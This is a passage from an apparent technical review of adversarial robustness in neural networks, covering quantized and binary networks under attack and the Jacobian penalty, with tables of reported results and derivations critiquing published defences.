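Tramèr and colleagues also defeated two ensembles that did not use low precision. One was trained with a penalty that made its members' predictions differ, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 48.4% to 0% at a budget of 0.01. Networks that differ in precision or training can evidently still be fooled by the same adversarial inputs.

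### Random choice of precision

Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Double-Win Quant*, found that when they rounded a single adversarially trained network to different precisions after training, adversarial inputs computed at one precision transferred poorly to another. Their defence switches between precisions at random during both training and prediction, so an attacker may compute a perturbation at one precision when the network is running at another.

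Random precision relies on the attacker not knowing which precision the network will use next, so it helps less if the attacker can try repeatedly. For example, if a perturbation works at only one of five equally likely precisions, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The attacker can also look for a perturbation that works at every precision. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021), which describes hardware for switching precision at random, includes such an attack, called E-PGD. The attacker is assumed to know the set of precisions and follows the gradient of the output averaged over all of them. This average can be computed exactly because there are only a few precisions, whereas random binary weights have far too many combinations. Since the attacker no longer has to guess the precision, any benefit that survives must come from the lack of a single perturbation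 that works at all of them, as in an ensemble.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* reports that random switching raised robust accuracy by 6.9 to 9.1 points under AutoAttack and by 5.0 to 24.5 points under Bandits, a gradient-free attack. The paper calls AutoAttack adaptive, but AutoAttack adapts its step sizes and isn't designed around random precision. The paper also treats the Bandits result as evidence against gradient masking. But a gradient-free attack works by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different images. Changing the precision between those outputs makes the comparison noisy, so the randomness can defeat this attack for the same reason it defeats PGD.

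Some attacks transfer well between precisions. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), adversarial patches computed on a 32-bit network remained effective on 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions. A patch can change a small region of the image by any amount, and Xu and colleagues had already found that rounding fails against large changes to a few pixels. *Breaking the Limits* still proposes random bit widths as a defence against patches, combined with adversarial training that includes the rounding.

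### Averaging over random roundings

Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, gave the attacker more help than Galloway and colleagues did. They rounded the input image and the network's final features at random, and combined the predictions from 16 draws. In the simplest form of random rounding, a value three quarters of the way from one level to the next is rounded up with probability 0.75 and down otherwise, so the result is correct on average. Their version can also choose more distant levels, with lower probability. One training penalty encourages the features to differ between draws, and another stops the levels from spreading apart.

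The attacker averaged over the same number of draws and used the smooth approximation to random choice that Farkya and colleagues used in training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) from 7.81% to 53.13%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.73% to 85.93%. Random rounding of the input alone reached 48.96% under the same attack, so the rest of the method added about four points.

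The network's true robust accuracy is probably even lower than 53.13%. Accuracy was 70.1% when the attacker drew one sample and fell steadily as the attacker drew more, so the attack may not have reached its full strength at 16 samples. At the larger budget of 0.1, the network had 24.79% accuracy under PGD but 20.12% under the one-step attack, which suggests that PGD was getting stuck.

Farkya and colleagues' comparisons don't settle the matter. One is with the diversity-trained ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to 0% accuracy. Another is with 4-bit defensive quantization. The two methods were almost equal under FGSM, at 50.1% and 49.8%, but defensive quantization had 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 89.41% for Farkya and colleagues' method. They also report that they could not reproduce defensive quantization on other datasets and attacks, which is another reason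 for caution about Lin and colleagues' results.

### Binary networks under ten attacks

Studies of binary networks often disagree because they use different attacks. *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a full-precision ResNet-18 with seven binary versions, each made by a different method, under ten attacks. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, it divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. The table gives this ratio for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Boundary and Evolutionary are decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class, while SPSA, NAttack and Square use the network's output scores.

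| Attack | Full precision | Range of the seven binary networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.87% | 0.00–4.64% |
| SPSA | 58.46% | 51.49–57.55% |
| NAttack | 7.10% | 1.34–15.91% |
| Square | 18.20% | 17.48–28.44% |
| Boundary | 63.67% | 68.09–74.84% |
| Evolutionary | 37.79% | 78.51–81.66% |

Every binary network is less robust than the full-precision one under PGD, although every one appears more robust under the decision-based attacks. PGD had the same budget and fooled two of the binary networks on every image they had classified correctly, so their 80% score under the Evolutionary attack only measures how poorly that attack finds adversarial images.

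Zhao and colleagues suggest that binary networks rely on smaller regions of the image, which an attacker without gradients has trouble finding. Rounding may also hinder such an attacker, because it can hide the effect of small changes, as it did in the ZOO attack.

They also found that adversarial inputs transferred easily between binary networks but poorly from the full-precision network to the binary ones. Inputs generated on a full-precision copy are therefore a poor test of a binary network, and those generated on a second binary network are likely to reveal more weaknesses.

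On ImageNet, unlike on CIFAR-10, the binary networks were more robust to white-box attacks than the full-precision network. They kept 5.72% to 26.33% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.46% for the full-precision network. The budget was only 0.003, less than one pixel level, because every binary network fell to 0% at 0.03. Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause with a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With 6,000 training images per class, the full-precision network was more robust, but the binary network overtook it as they reduced the number towards 1,200. Narrowing both networks to an eighth of their width had the same effect, but changing the image resolution did not. The binary networks' advantage on ImageNet seems to depend on how well each network fits its training data, and not just on the rounding.

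### Ordinary 8-bit networks

Rehman and Shafique tested 8-bit networks on brain recordings from nine people who imagined one of four movements, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They trained EEGNet and ShallowConvNet three times each for every person. Their PGD attack used 20 steps and five restarts. It changed the standardised recordings, so its budgets have no physical unit.

They compared 8-bit rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. To measure transfer between two versions of a network, they computed

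transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transfer) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that inputs computed on the other version work as well as a direct attack. The cosine compares the compressed network's input gradients with those at full precision. The results at a budget of 0.005 follow.

| Network | Clean | Direct PGD | Transfer from full precision | Transfer to full precision | Gradient cosine |
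|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | – | – | – |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit during training | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, half the weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| ShallowConvNet, full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% | – | – | – |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 57.60% | 42.08% | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
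| ShallowConvNet, half the weights pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed accuracy under direct attack by about 0.3 points, and attacks transferred almost perfectly in both directions between the rounded and unrounded networks. Pruning made transferred attacks somewhat less effective but gave no real protection against direct ones.

Most of these tests simulated 8-bit arithmetic, so Rehman and Shafique also took networks from one training run and ran them on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. The device's predictions matched the simulation's on 95% to 98% of clean and attacked inputs, although some of EEGNet's operations remained at full precision. The study covers one dataset and two small networks, neither of them adversarially trained.

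The same experiment shows how a ratio of attacked to clean accuracy can mislead. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70% of EEGNet's weights, clean accuracy fell to 25.96%, close to chance, and accuracy under PGD was 24.01%. The ratio was therefore 92%, compared with 40% for the working full-precision network. This is an extreme case, but the ratio in *ARBiBench* could also favour a binary network that gets only the easier images right.

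Results from microcontrollers seem to contradict the finding that 8-bit rounding makes no difference. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Costa and Pinto (2024) in which an 8-bit ResNet resisted several attacks that fooled the full-precision version. They then ran their own attack. The attacker sends 50,000 images to the device, records only the predicted classes, and trains a full-precision substitute network on them. The attacker then generates adversarial inputs by running FGSM and PGD on the substitute with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results from both studies are below.

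| Study | Attack | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Pinto | None | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Costa and Pinto | ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Costa and Pinto | Square, ℓ∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Costa and Pinto | Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Costa and Pinto | GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | None | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | FGSM through a substitute | 51.1% | 50.0% |
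| Huckelberry and colleagues | PGD through a substitute | 40.2% | 38.0% |

The 8-bit network resists ZOO and Square Attack, which both rely on small changes in the output scores. An 8-bit output has at most 256 levels, so rounding may hide a small change in a probability. Boundary and GeoDA need only the predicted class, and they fooled both the 8-bit and full-precision networks on most images. Their perturbations were larger on the 8-bit network (0.08, compared with 0.01 for Boundary and 0.03 for GeoDA at full precision), so rounding seems to have made their search harder too.

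With the substitute, the attacker no longer has to search through the rounding, and the difference between the two versions nearly disappears. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Their figures fit a simpler explanation, that both versions have much the same adversarial inputs and rounding blocks some ways of finding them. On a second task, detecting whether a person is in the picture, the attack also worked about equally well on both versions, lowering accuracy by only 10 to 13 points.

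The evidence is less uniform outside images and brain recordings. *GenoArmory* (2025) tested attacks on models trained on DNA sequences and found that rounding weights and activations to 8 bits made the attacks less successful. The effect was large for the DNABERT-2 family and minimal for another. Attacks were more successful under a quantization method designed to remove unusually large values than under the standard methods.

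### Bit width and perturbation size

Rounding arithmetic suggests why quantizing to 8 bits changes so little. Suppose activations lie between 0 and 6, spread evenly within the rounding steps, and a perturbation changes each one by 0.1. At 8 bits the levels are 0.024 apart, and rounding increases the mean-square change by at most 1.4%. At 2 bits the levels are 2 apart, and rounding makes the mean-square change 20 times as large.

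*Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that rounding errors compound an adversarial perturbation from layer to layer until the output flips. Lin and colleagues observed this kind of growth at low bit widths, but Rehman and Shafique found no sign of it at 8 bits.

Rounding to 4 bits can reduce a network's accuracy even without an attack. In *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026), four image classifiers kept most of their clean accuracy at 8 and 6 bits but lost about 12% to 17% at 4 bits. The two models with the larger pretraining dataset lost the most. When a 4-bit network and a higher-precision version differ in accuracy under attack, the difference may therefore partly reflect the loss of accuracy from rounding.

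The size of the perturbation explains some of the remaining disagreement. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, 2-bit and 4-bit versions of an ImageNet ResNet-34 kept more accuracy than the 32-bit version under small perturbations, but their accuracy fell faster as the perturbations grew. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar reversal with 3-bit rounding after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The binary networks' advantage on ImageNet also appeared under very small perturbations. But on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found binary networks weaker at nearly every perturbation size, so size can't be the only cause.

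Adversarially trained networks need separate tests because Song, Fallon and Li saw severe losses with 3-bit weights. The damage should be much smaller with 8-bit weights, whose levels are about 36 times closer together over the same range. Fu and colleagues started from adversarially trained networks, and the poor transfer they found means that rounding changed which perturbations work. If a perturbation fails after rounding, a different one may still work, so an engineer has to attack the rounded network directly to measure its robust accuracy.

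## The Jacobian penalty and the distance to the decision boundary

Jacobian regularisation acts only through the training loss, by penalising the input Jacobian J. Like the penalty in defensive quantization, it helps only if the gaps between the logits stay wide while the network amplifies input perturbations less.

### Origins

Penalties on the input gradient are older than the study of adversarial inputs. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added one to the loss so that small changes in an input would leave the output unchanged. They expected such a network to do better on new data. Training with this penalty takes two backward passes, one to compute the gradient and one to find how it depends on the weights. They had already reported better character recognition with this method in *Improving generalization performance in character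 recognition* (1991).

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to defending against adversarial inputs. They first trained a separate network to remove perturbations from handwritten digits. It removed most of them, but an attacker who targeted both networks together needed smaller perturbations than were needed against the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself had to become less sensitive. They wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network, but this required too much computation, so they penalised the sum of the norms of the individual layers' Jacobians.

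With this penalty, the average perturbation needed to fool Gu and Rigazio's four MNIST networks grew by 8% to 27%. The error on clean digits rose by up to half a percentage point, and the attack still succeeded on every image. A simpler method, training with random noise on the input, achieved much of the same gain. In one network it raised the average perturbation size from 0.087 to 0.095, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since that test.

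### Three penalties

J_k is row k of the Jacobian, the gradient of logit k. Jakubovitz and Giryes compared their penalty with two others from 2017, the input-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez and the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko. For one image with correct class y, the three penalties are as follows.

| Penalty | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | ‖J‖_F² = Σ_k ‖J_k‖₂² |
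| Input gradient | ‖∇ₓL‖₂² = ‖Σ_k p_k (J_k − J_y)‖₂² |
| Cross-Lipschitz | Σ_k Σ_j ‖J_k − J_j‖₂² |

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. The Jacobian penalty treats all classes alike, whereas the input-gradient penalty weights each class by its probability p_k and so nearly vanishes on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) consider this weighting sensible, since only images near a boundary need protection.

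The cross-Lipschitz penalty is closer to the Jacobian penalty than it looks. Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ_k Σ_j ‖J_k − J_j‖₂² = 2K‖J‖_F² − 2‖Σ_k J_k‖₂²

The last term measures what the rows have in common. This common part moves all the logits up or down together, which changes neither the probabilities nor the prediction. The network's last linear layer can remove it by subtracting the average logit from every logit. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is then exactly 2K times the squared Jacobian norm. With matched strengths, the two penalties should therefore produce much the same networks.

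Jakubovitz and Giryes preferred their own penalty partly because it takes less computation. For K classes, it needs the norms of K gradients, whereas the cross-Lipschitz penalty compares K(K − 1)/2 pairs of gradients, or 4,950 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They left the cross-Lipschitz penalty out of their CIFAR-100 tests because it ran too slowly, although the identity above removes the need to compute the pairs one by one.

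In the training loss they used the norm without the square:

Loss = Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ √(Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F²)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient with respect to J stays the same size as J shrinks, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty would shrink too. Because the square root applies to the whole sum, the penalty grows more slowly than the cross-entropy as the batch gets larger, so the same λ has a weaker effect in a larger batch.

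### A bound on the distance

The link between J and robustness comes from the geometry that DeepFool uses. For a rival class k, the logit gap is z_y − z_k, and its gradient is J_y − J_k. If the logits were linear, the gap would fall fastest along the direction opposite to this gradient, by ‖J_y − J_k‖₂ per unit of distance. The nearest boundary would then be at

d* = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / ‖J_y − J_k‖₂

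To bring in the whole Jacobian, Jakubovitz and Giryes used the fact that the squared length of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared lengths:

‖J_y − J_k‖₂² ≤ 2(‖J_y‖₂² + ‖J_k‖₂²) ≤ 2‖J‖_F²

Taking the square root and substituting it into the formula for d* gives their bound:

d* ≥ min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

The bound is tight only if J_y and J_k are exact opposites and all the other rows are zero. If there are ten rows of equal length, all perpendicular to each other, the bound underestimates the distance by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With 1,000 classes, the factor would be about 32.

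The bound holds only for the linear approximation at x, so the real boundary may be closer if the logits curve between x and the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a version without this limitation by replacing the gradient difference at x with the largest one anywhere the perturbation can reach. The Jacobian penalty does not control that maximum, because it acts on J only at the training images.

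### Shrinking the logits

A smaller Jacobian norm improves the bound only if the gap between the logits does not shrink in proportion. Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, with logits z₁ = 3x₁ and z₂ = 3x₂, so its Jacobian J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). At x = (1, 0) the logits are 3 and 0, and the network correctly chooses class 1. The decision boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. Dividing J by 3 reduces the logits to 1 and 0 but does not move the boundary, so the distance from x to the boundary stays the same.

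| At x = (1, 0) | Original | J divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Logit gap | 3 | 1 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Lower bound on the distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| Length of the input gradient | 0.201 | 0.380 |

The Jacobian norm falls threefold, but the decision boundary does not move. The input-gradient penalty instead rises in this example when the logits shrink. A network can lower this penalty by making its logits very large, which masks the gradient but does not move the boundary either.

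The cross-entropy term counteracts the shrinking because smaller gaps make predictions less confident. In the example, dividing J by 3 lowers the penalty by 2.83λ and raises the cross-entropy by 0.265, so it reduces the total loss only if λ exceeds about 0.094.

One can also work out where the shrinking stops. Suppose training may change only the scale s in z₁ = sx₁ and z₂ = sx₂. For this one image the loss is

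log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + λ√2 s

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + eˢ) = √2 λ. The left side is the probability of the wrong class, so training shrinks the logits until that probability reaches √2 λ. This is 1.4% at λ = 0.01, where the logit gap is 4.2, and 14% at λ = 0.1, where the gap is 1.8. Above about λ = 0.35, the best scale is zero, and the network no longer distinguishes the classes.

The penalty can also increase the distance to the boundary. Suppose we add a third input that is zero for this image, and the rows of J are (3, 0, 4) and (0, 3, −4). The gap is still 3, but an attacker can now change the third input, so the distance to the boundary is only 0.33. If training removes the dependence on that input, the norm falls from 7.07 to 4.24 and the distance rises to 0.707. The cross-entropy on this image doesn't change, so it doesn't offset the reduction in the penalty.

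In a trained network both things can happen at once. One can't tell them apart from the Jacobian norm alone, so one has to measure the distance to the decision boundary too.

### Gradient norms and adversarial training

Penalising gradients is closely related to training on attacked images. To first order, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. FGSM is designed to achieve this increase. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. The norm that limits the perturbation thus determines which norm of the gradient matters, and the two are called dual norms.

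Suppose each of the 3,072 entries of g has size 0.001. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can then raise the loss by up to 0.001 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 0.096. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and no other perturbation of that length raises the loss more. If each input value instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects on the loss would cancel, and the typical change would be about 55 times smaller.

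Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this to connect the two defences. If a developer trains on the average of the clean loss and the loss after a small attack, then to first order the training loss is

L + (ε/2)‖g‖

with the norm dual to the attacker's. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images therefore amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, and double backpropagation amounts to training against ℓ2 attacks.

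The correspondence was tested on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with one method at one of several strengths. Gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training all gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across the networks, so penalising one also reduced the other.

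The attack in this test had a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The linear approximation is much more reliable at that size, so the result doesn't establish that a gradient penalty can replace PGD training at the usual budget. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, the average gradient between the clean and attacked image was about twice the gradient at the clean image, even with a budget of 0.08%. In the same networks, gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images, so penalising gradients only at training images may not reduce them on new images.

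Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that in many common networks with freshly initialised weights, ‖g‖₁ grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side gives 64 times as many inputs, so the loss should rise about eight times as much for the same change per pixel. Their trained networks showed similar growth, although strong PGD training eventually removed it.

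Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, extended the link from the input gradient to J itself. Since g = Jᵀ(p − e), and no entry of p − e is larger than 1, ‖g‖₁ can't exceed ‖J‖₁,₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J. The length of p − e is at most √2, which gives a similar limit for ℓ2 attacks:

ℓ∞ attack: L + ε‖g‖₁ ≤ L + ε‖J‖₁,₁

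ℓ2 attack: L + ε‖g‖₂ ≤ L + √2 ε‖J‖_F

Wu and Li replaced the last term with ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F², which is never smaller and leads to the squared penalty. A network with a low Jacobian-penalised loss therefore has a low loss under attack, as long as the linear approximation holds. The bound is loose for confident networks, where p − e is close to zero. Wu and Li acknowledged that the bound could make the penalty too strong and added an adjustable factor.

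The penalties were tested on a small fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits and attacked with 20-step PGD. The perturbation budgets were 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average squared Frobenius norm for the ℓ2 test and the average ‖J‖₁,₁ for the ℓ∞ test.

| Attack | Penalty strength | Average Jacobian measure | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
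|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0 | 1,280 | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 2,289 | 89.5% | 70.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8% | 88.7% |

The penalty also helped on clean digits, probably because any regularisation can help a lot with so few training images. Almost all of the robustness came from the first reduction in the Jacobian. In the ℓ2 test, the stronger penalty cut the squared Jacobian norm by another 70% but added only 0.9 points of accuracy under attack. The ℓ∞ budget was a tenth of the 0.3 often used for MNIST, and Wu and Li did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

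They also proved a bound on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new images than on the training images. The bound gets smaller as the Jacobian norm falls, which fits the experiments, but it is far too large to guarantee anything. One factor in it is 12r√(P/n), where r is the average ‖J‖₁,₁, P the number of weights and n the number of training images. For their network, with roughly 110,000 weights and r = 76.7, this factor alone is over 9,000, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

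### The whole Jacobian and the layer norms

For a network of linear layers and ReLU units, the Jacobian at x is a product of matrices:

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D cannot lengthen a vector, so the amplification at every x is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values. The orthogonality penalty in defensive quantization is meant to control this bound.

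The product of the layers' norms is often a very loose upper bound on their combined norm. Suppose one linear layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their combined norm is 1.

The Jacobian penalty accounts for such cancellation because it measures the layers together. In the example, the Jacobian has a norm of √2 (the Frobenius norm of the two-by-two identity matrix), so the penalty would change the network little, whereas a penalty on the separate layers would force both to change.

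Penalising only the first part of the network works less well than penalising all of it. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the second-to-last layer of their MNIST network, and then that of the layer before it. The average distance to the boundary, as a share of the image's length, was 0.342 with the full penalty, 0.282 with the first partial penalty, 0.232 with the second, and 0.207 with none. They suggest that the unpenalised layers at the end amplified the signal again. Fixing the weights of those layers during training raised the first partial result to 0.296 but lowered the second to 0.225.

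### What Jakubovitz and Giryes measured

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally and then continued training with the penalty. This lets a developer start from an existing network, and it takes less computation than using the penalty throughout. On MNIST it also worked slightly better, with a clean accuracy of 98.44% and a relative distance of 0.342, compared with 98.35% and 0.329 when they used the penalty from the start.

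Their MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their CIFAR-10 network had eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. They set λ to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They measured robustness by running DeepFool on each image, dividing the length of the perturbation it found by the length of the image, and averaging these ratios.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, relative distance | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, relative distance |
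|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty nearly tripled the distance without lowering clean accuracy, and adding adversarial training increased it to five times the original. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the relative distance was 0.0061 with ordinary training, 0.0155 with the penalty and 0.0334 with both the penalty and adversarial training.

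For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values near the middle of the range, the average distance to the decision boundary rises from about 0.34 to 0.95 with the penalty and 1.7 with both methods. The last two exceed the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But these figures can't be converted into robust accuracy, because an average doesn't show how many images are within 0.5 of the boundary, and DeepFool may miss closer adversarial inputs.

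#### How much of the change was shrinking

On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the average Jacobian norm. The penalty reduced it from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the relative distance rose only from 0.207 to 0.342, a factor of 1.7. If the distance behaves like the gap divided by the norm, the gaps must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. So most of the fall in the norm probably came from smaller logits, as in the two-input example, and the rest from a real change in the boundary.

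Only the ratios are safe to use. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.14 and a relative distance of 0.207 would imply a typical logit gap below about 0.4, which is implausibly small for a network with 99% accuracy, so Jakubovitz and Giryes may have measured the norm on a different scale.

The Jacobian norm also fell less at the perturbed images found by DeepFool, where it mattered more, than at the clean images. At the perturbed images it fell by a factor of 3.4, from 0.188 to 0.055. Adversarial training alone lowered it there to 0.143 and left it almost unchanged at the clean images.

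Strengthening the penalty eventually reduced the distance. On MNIST the distance peaked at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 it was slightly lower, at 0.335, and clean accuracy had dropped to 95.24%. On CIFAR-10 the distance kept rising to 0.0483 at λ = 2, where clean accuracy was 86.30%, then fell to 0.0460 at λ = 5, where clean accuracy was 81.46%. A developer willing to give up nearly three points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore get a larger distance than the one in the table.

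#### How fair the comparisons were

The ranking of the penalties is less certain than the table suggests. Jakubovitz and Giryes reported a range of strengths only for their own penalty. The MNIST figures for the other two penalties come from networks trained with the penalty from the start, whereas the Jacobian figure comes from the better two-stage training. The cross-Lipschitz penalty reached 0.300 with two-stage training, so the difference in training explains only a small part of the gap.

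Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of every method and found the reverse order on CIFAR-10, where the input-gradient penalty did better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty at high strengths. They did not test the Jacobian penalty, but it is closely related to the cross-Lipschitz penalty, so much of its lead in Jakubovitz and Giryes' results may be due to their choice of strengths.

Adversarial training also performed poorly here. On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that replacing half of each batch with DeepFool images gave a distance to the decision boundary of 0.187, shorter than with no defence. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, so training on its images may push the boundary only slightly further away. PGD training uses the whole perturbation budget and would have been a harder test.

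Under FGSM, the networks with the Jacobian penalty kept higher accuracy than those with either of the other penalties or with adversarial training alone. The third attack, JSMA, changes one pixel at a time, choosing the one that most influences the output. The Jacobian penalty gave the best results against JSMA on CIFAR-10, but the input-gradient penalty did better on MNIST.

Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the MNIST result to the choice of norm. Changing 4 pixels by 1 and changing 400 pixels by 0.1 both give an ℓ2 length of 2, so a defence based on that length treats them alike. JSMA, however, is designed to change as few pixels as possible, which may be why the Jacobian penalty helps less against it. This doesn't explain why the input-gradient penalty did better, because that penalty also uses the ℓ2 norm.

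They also argue that a small Jacobian makes the decision boundary less curved, which should protect against a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. They approximate the second derivatives of each logit by products of its first derivatives. But their networks used ReLU and max pooling, so the logits are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, whatever the size of J.

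Jakubovitz and Giryes did not test their networks with PGD or a black-box attack. FGSM takes a single step, and DeepFool relies on the same kind of linear approximation as the distance bound. Wu and Li's PGD results suggest that some of the gain remains under a multi-step attack, but only for a small network on MNIST and at small perturbation budgets.

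## Computing the Jacobian penalty on large networks

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the Jacobian penalty on datasets with at most 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and computing the penalty exactly for that many classes would make training extremely slow.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of a single number with respect to everything it depends on. One backward pass from the logit z_k gives one row of J, so the whole matrix takes K passes for K classes, whereas ordinary training needs only one pass, from the loss. Updating the weights then requires differentiating a second time, through the computation that produced each row. The amount of computation in both steps grows in proportion to K.

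### Estimating the norm from one random direction

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced the K passes with one. They backpropagate from a random mixture of the logits, v·z = Σ v_k z_k, where v is a random vector of K numbers with length 1. This gives vᵀJ, a weighted sum of the rows of J, and

‖J‖_F² = K · E‖vᵀJ‖₂²

where E is the average over all directions of v. For each training batch, the algorithm is:

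1. Compute the logits z for every image.
2. For each image, draw K numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector to get v.
3. Backpropagate from v·z to the image, which gives vᵀJ.
4. Multiply the squared length of vᵀJ by K and average over the batch.
5. Multiply the result by λ/2, add it to the loss and backpropagate to the weights.

One formula in the paper omits the factor K, although the algorithm includes it. Omitting K would make the penalty 1,000 times weaker on ImageNet.

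Expanding the squared length of vᵀJ shows why the estimate is right on average. The expansion is a sum of terms v_j v_k (J_j · J_k). For two different classes, v_j v_k is as often positive as negative, so it averages zero. The squares v_k² add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/K. The average squared length of vᵀJ is therefore 1/K times the sum of the squared row lengths of J.

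A small case confirms this. Let J have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that ‖J‖_F² = 9 + 1 = 10. A random unit vector is v = (cos t, sin t), which gives vᵀJ = (3 cos t, sin t). The estimate is

2(9 cos² t + sin² t) = 10 + 8 cos 2t

It ranges from 2, when v picks out only the second row, to 18, when v picks out only the first. Its average over all angles is 10.

Single estimates are therefore noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.7 in this example. Hoffman and colleagues proved that the variance is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2) times the square of the true value. For ten classes, this limits the standard deviation to 1.22 times the true value, and averaging over 100 images with similar Jacobian norms lowers the limit to about 12% of the true value. The limit for a single estimate rises only slightly with more classes, to 1.41 times the true value for ImageNet. The noise is greatest when all the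 rows of the Jacobian point along one line and vanishes when they are perpendicular and equally long.

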